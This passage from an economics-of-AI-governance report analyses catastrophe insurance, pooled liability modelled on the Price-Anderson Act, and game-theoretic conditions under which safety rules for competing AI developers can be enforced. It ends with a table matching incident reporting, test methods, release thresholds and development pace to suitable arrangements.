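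Trout therefore proposes requiring insurance only from the few developers at the frontier and only for named catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary, as large companies often do. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer that much cover, so governments would encourage the developers to set up the jointly owned insurer described earlier, and threaten to make the insurance industry form one if the developers refused. With only one insurer, no rival insurer could free-ride on its safety research.

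Premiums alone would not slow a developer down. Insurers told Trout that for much smaller policies, they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, far less than the $3 billion that a firm in the example gains by rushing. The insurer would have more influence through its conditions, for instance by refusing to cover a developer that did not isolate its tests.

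It would also have to judge a technology that changes every few months, with almost no record of past disasters. Trout accepts that insurers struggle with dangers nobody has thought of, but replies that a government agency would too. He also takes seriously the worry that private supervision could leave governments with less expertise.

### Paying for each other's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes American nuclear operators partly liable for each other's accidents. Operators buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, so the public might have to pay the rest of the cost of a larger disaster.

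AI developers could have a similar scheme. Suppose each of five developers carries $20 billion of insurance, and one of them causes $50 billion of harm. Its own insurance pays the first $20 billion, and all five developers split the remaining $30 billion equally, at $6 billion each. The victims receive full compensation. Each developer also has a strong reason to check whether its rivals are careful, because a rival with a 5% chance of causing such a disaster exposes each of the others to an expected loss of $300 million.

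Pooled liability seems unfair to a careful developer, which has to pay for a disaster it did not cause and could not prevent alone. It would be easier to defend if developers could inspect each other through a trusted third party and charge careless ones more, because they could then see and influence the conduct they are liable for.

The nuclear record also suggests that sharing the cost of accidents is not enough to make firms supervise each other. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but operators pay into it only after an accident. Trout points out that they did not create their own insurer or an effective inspection system until after Three Mile Island, four years later. He thinks AI developers would take more notice of an annual premium.

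## When do common rules do better than each firm's own choice?

A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused could decide for itself how careful to be. Liability often falls short of that, and then a common rule may do better, provided that it covers those who could cause the harm, developers obey it, and whoever writes it knows what to require.

### Breaking the rule has to cost more than it gains

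*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from January 2026. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

The earlier two-firm example shows how much enforcement a rule needs. With L = 10, a firm gets 5 if both firms are careful, 6 if it alone is hasty and 2 if both are hasty, all in billions of dollars. If firm A expects B to obey a rule requiring care, A gains 6 − 5 = 1 by breaking it. Suppose inspectors catch a hasty firm with probability p and it then pays a penalty F. A obeys the rule if

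p × F > 1.

The penalty has to exceed $4 billion if the chance of detection is 25%, but only $2 billion if the chance is 50%.

A rule is harder to enforce if firms expect each other to break it. If A expects B to be hasty, A gets nothing by being careful and $2 billion by being hasty, so the expected penalty for haste, p × F, has to exceed $2 billion. At a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $8 billion.

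Mistaken accusations also weaken a rule. If inspectors catch 25% of hasty firms but also accuse 10% of careful ones, being careful lowers a firm's chance of a penalty by only 15 percentage points. The penalty then has to exceed about $6.7 billion to deter haste.

A hasty firm in the example has sales of $8 billion, so the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost it $240 million. That is too little to deter the firm, even if detection is certain. The EU's power to order a company to withdraw a model could be a stronger deterrent. If a withdrawal cost the firm $5 billion, a 25% chance of one would be enough to make it obey.

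Some carelessness is very hard to detect, such as skipping an internal test that nobody outside the firm knows about. If the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $100 billion, which few firms could pay. In such cases, a rule works better if it requires something an outsider can see, such as having an evaluator present during the test.

### Firms that meet again can enforce a standard themselves

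Developers release one model after another, so each can threaten to be hasty in future releases if a rival is hasty now. Suppose A and B are both careful until one of them breaks the standard, after which both are hasty forever. Let d be the value a firm places today on a dollar received next period. It is below 1 because investors are impatient and the firm may not survive.

A firm that keeps to the standard gets 5 in every period, which is worth 5 / (1 − d) in total. A firm that breaks it gets 6 now and 2 in every later period. It does better to keep to the standard if

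5 / (1 − d) ≥ 6 + 2d / (1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 5 ≥ 6 − 4d, so d has to be at least 0.25.

If the rival notices only after four periods, the hasty firm gets 6 in each of those periods and 2 in each period after that. The condition becomes 5 ≥ 6 − 4d⁴, so d⁴ must be at least 0.25 and d at least about 0.71. For a firm with d = 0.5, keeping to the standard is worth 10. Breaking it is worth 8 if the rival reacts in the next period, but 11.5 if the rival takes four periods to notice.

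Quick disclosure therefore makes a standard easier to sustain, even if nobody can impose a fine. If developers release a model every three months, four periods last a year. Most incidents disclosed in 2026 became known in less than a year, but a skipped test that causes no incident might never become known.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find something similar in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models the slowdown that Amodei proposed. Two firms choose at each moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms can agree to advance no faster than safety research and threaten to race if either breaks the agreement.

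Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The model's formulas then imply that the agreement can't hold if getting ahead of safety research brings a yearly risk of disaster below 5%. At a risk of 5.5%, the agreement can hold only if new AI models stay hidden inside a company for no more than about five months. At 7.5%, the limit is about two years and eight months. From 10%, the agreement can hold however long AI models stay hidden.

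Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting embedded evaluators reveal their unreleased progress. Faster safety research would also help. If it moved at three-quarters of the firms' top speed, the 5% and 10% thresholds would halve. But in the version with hidden progress, racing is also a stable outcome however short the delay is, so better information makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

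In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can do harm. Each firm would like its rival to stop first. If it will hear of the rival's stop within a week, it loses little by waiting, but if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first rule out an outcome in which both stop early, which becomes possible again only once detection is very fast. A rule that made all firms stop on the same date would avoid this waiting.

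Players retaliated in the laboratory experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. In the researchers' simulation, with the default settings and a maximum risk of 90%, the most successful strategy began with Safe and then responded to the rival's last move. When the maximum risk was 60%, the most successful strategy began with Unsafe. So a willingness to retaliate supports a standard only if the players start out careful.

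Retaliation also puts the public in more danger, because the firm that retaliates becomes hasty too. A fine punishes the firm that broke the rule without making another firm hasty. If A wrongly suspects B of haste, A's retaliation can start a race between two careful firms.

### A final winner weakens the threat

A firm can retaliate only if the rivalry continues. Suppose that in each period there is a 50% chance that one firm wins for good. A firm with d = 0.4 would normally keep to the standard, but the chance of later retaliation is now halved, so its effective d is 0.2. This is below the required 0.25, so the firm breaks the standard. If breaking the standard also makes the firm more likely to win, it gains more than 1 by doing so, and the required d is higher still.

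If everyone knows which release will decide the race, both firms will rush that release, because neither can retaliate afterwards. Being careful with the release before it can't prevent that rush, so they have no reason to be careful then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier release, including the next one.

AI competition may never produce a final winner, but Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that even technology races with no set end tend to leave one company dominant. Developers that expect this will value each other's goodwill less, so an agreement between them will need outside penalties.

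### The rule has to reach whoever can cause the harm

A rule that covers OpenAI and Google but not a developer in another country may provide most of the benefit of a worldwide rule or almost none, depending on how the developers' precautions combine.

Public goods are benefits that everyone shares whether or not they helped to provide them. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes them by how individual contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, as when colleagues collect money for a present. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. For example, a surprise party stays secret only if every guest keeps quiet. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when a group of walkers needs just one good map.

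A common rule can be well worth having even if it doesn't cover every developer. Suppose there are five developers, and each one's agents break into 100 websites a year. If a rule halves that number at four of them, the total falls from 500 to 300.

A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it. This is a weakest-link risk, so a rule has to cover nearly every developer whose model is capable enough to help. But if the developer it misses is a year behind, the rule still gives society a year to prepare vaccines and other defences.

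Accidents are different because a rule that leaves out one developer can still prevent most of the danger, even when any developer could cause a catastrophe alone. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. If a rule leads four of them to cut their own risk to 1% while the fifth stays at 5%, the total falls to about 9%. If the fifth won so many customers from the others that its own risk doubled to 10%, the total would be about 14%, still lower than with no rule.

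In Polborn's weakest-link model, the risk of catastrophe depends on the most reckless player. Polborn compares this to physicists' fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. If that had been possible, American restraint would not have protected anyone from a German bomb.

People are less tempted to free-ride on a weakest-link good than on other public goods, because anyone who contributes less than the others reduces their own benefit. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. But Polborn argues that competition makes this result much less reassuring. A developer with tight restrictions may lose customers to one without them.

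Research on safeguards is often closer to a best-shot problem, because one developer's discovery can protect everyone if that developer shares it. Developers don't all need to do the same research, but each may wait for another to pay for it. Joint funding therefore makes more sense than requiring every firm to run its own research programme.

Governments can influence some foreign developers by making market access conditional on testing, as LaForge and Orr propose. PYMNTS reports that LaForge and Orr also want the participating countries to share testing facilities and an incident monitoring system, and to prepare a common position for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Conditions on market access could influence a Chinese company that wants to sell in India or Japan, but would have little effect on a military project or a company willing to sell only in its home market.

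It would also do little about an open-weight model that someone can download from abroad. For weakest-link risks, a rule has to apply before the developer publishes the weights. For risks that add up, governments could regulate the companies that run the model for customers and accept that some users will escape the rule.

### Somebody has to know what to require

Suppose five developers face the same danger, and there are five possible safeguards, each with an independent 30% chance of working. If a rule makes all the developers use the same safeguard, there is a 30% chance that it works. If each tries a different one, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. They can then all adopt one that works.

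This experiment doesn't leave more developers unprotected in the meantime. On average, safeguards fail for 3.5 of the five developers, whether they all use the same one or different ones. But if they all use the same one, there is a 70% chance that it fails for all five at once, as several developers' test set-ups failed together when they relied on Irregular.

The case for variety is much weaker for a weakest-link risk, because an attacker needs only one model whose safeguard fails. A common safeguard has a 30% chance of protecting every model, but the chance that five different ones all work is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Developers would do better to try the alternatives in closed tests before release, then all adopt the best one.

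Developers can learn from trying different safeguards only if they can compare results. If each measures success differently or hides its failures, they won't know which safeguard to copy. This is a reason to agree early on how to report results, while leaving the choice of safeguard open for longer.

An early standard can keep a poor method in use. Developers will have paid for equipment and staff to comply with it, so they may oppose a better method that makes them pay again. They may also train their models to do well on the official test without making them safer in other ways. A standard that expires after a year unless renewed would reduce these problems, as would one that specifies a result and lets each developer choose how to achieve it.

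Even careful experts can base a limit on a wrong theory. Polborn describes an early hydrogen bomb test that was 2.5 times as powerful as calculated, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would be nearly inert. A limit on AI capabilities could look just as precise and still omit an equally important risk.

Firms can also treat a minimum standard as a maximum, as the German carmakers did. AI developers could do so without an agreement, because a firm gains little by exceeding the standard if customers and courts treat every model that meets it as equally safe. Publishing each model's actual results would preserve some of the reward for doing better than the minimum.

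Similar products may also make a race more likely. Choi and colleagues find that firms are more inclined to release a product too early as their technologies become more alike. They did not study whether safety standards encourage early release, but a rule that made developers build their models the same way might.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

A rule can also do harm by addressing a problem that doesn't exist. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tried to work out when this happens in *To regulate or not*. In their model, two players race over a number of rounds towards a large final prize. Safe players spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move faster (1.5 times normal speed in the main example), but risk a setback that loses them everything. Players tend to copy whoever does well.

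In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income from each round. If two safe players each earn an average of 1 per round, an unsafe player who meets a safe one earns 3, because it takes the whole prize in less time, and the safe player earns almost nothing. Two unsafe players earn 1.5 each. If the chance of a setback is r, the unsafe players' earnings fall to 3(1 − r) against a safe player and 1.5(1 − r) against each other.

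The players are better off if both are safe when 1 is more than 1.5(1 − r), which means r is above 33%. But safe play spreads only if it earns more in total against the two kinds of opponent. It earns 1 + 0, and unsafe play earns 3(1 − r) + 1.5(1 − r), so r has to be above 78%. This creates three zones:

| Chance of a setback | What players do without a rule | What a rule requiring safety does |
|---|---|---|
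| Below 33% | Mostly unsafe | Makes them worse off |
| 33% to 78% | Mostly unsafe | Makes them better off |
| Above 78% | Mostly safe | Has no effect |

At a 60% risk, two unsafe players earn 0.6 each, and a common rule would raise this to 1. At a 20% risk, they earn 1.2 each, and the same rule would lower this to 1. With more than two players, the middle zone grows and the top zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe player who wins.

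If the prize is very distant, income from each round matters more and most players choose safety without a rule. They can be too cautious. Han and colleagues find that at some low and intermediate levels of risk, players would earn more on average if they took more risks, and that less monitoring would help.

However, the model counts only the players' own earnings. Suppose each setback also causes outsiders a loss of 1 on the same scale. A rule then does good overall once r is above 20%, rather than 33%. With a loss of 9, the threshold falls to about 5%. Regulation that looks harmful in the original model could therefore be well justified for a technology that endangers people outside the industry. The model supports a lighter approach mainly where the developer and its willing customers bear the risk.

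Its percentages also depend on the assumption that unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. Nobody knows the true figure, or whether AI resembles the short race or the long one. Han and colleagues leave out the possibility that an accident could reduce public trust and delay the whole industry, which would make carelessness less profitable.

A follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), proposes a compromise in which developers may act independently or make a binding promise to be safe, and only those who break a promise are penalized. It finds that this produces good outcomes in every short race it considers. The compromise avoids punishing useful risk-taking and gives careful firms a promise they can rely on. But if one reckless developer could cause the harm alone, the rule has to bind that developer even if it makes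 no promise.

### Which arrangement suits which matter?

The conditions favour a law requiring firms to report incidents. Each firm gains by keeping quiet about its own incidents, but victims and evaluators can expose some of the firms that do. Every additional report is useful, so the law can help without covering the whole world. Lawmakers also don't have to know which safeguard is best. A short reporting deadline also makes other standards easier to sustain.

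Test methods need experts who can change them quickly. An industry body could manage the methods if independent scientists shared control and any developer could run extra tests.

Each firm can set its own release thresholds for risks that fall mainly on its customers, but a risk that one developer could impose on everyone needs a legal limit. Developers may also need a common minimum for how long they give defenders to prepare for a release. *The Oracle's Gambit* points out that a developer weighs what it loses by delaying against the defenders' safety, so it may give them less time than is best for society. The paper doesn't model competition between developers, which would probably shorten that time further.

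The pace of development is the hardest thing to govern with a common rule. Cheating could be very profitable, progress is easy to hide before release, and foreign rivals might not take part. A private agreement between firms might also break antitrust law. For now, these conditions favour letting each firm set its own pace, with evaluators inside the leading companies to make a later agreement possible.

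| Matter | Arrangement the conditions favour | Main reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Law with short deadlines and large penalties | A firm that reports alone may lose customers, while others benefit from the lesson | Firms reporting fully and quickly without a law |
| Test methods | Expert body that revises them often, with firms free to do more | Outsiders need comparable results, but the best tests keep changing | Large developers gaining control of the body |
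| Release thresholds | Legal limits for catastrophic risks, each firm's own limits for the rest | One developer can endanger people everywhere | No reliable test for the danger, or capable developers beyond the law's reach |
| Pace of development | Each firm's own decision, with embedded evaluators | Nobody can yet verify a slowdown or bind every serious rival | Reliable inspection, foreign participation and strong evidence of a severe danger, which would favour a government-backed limit |
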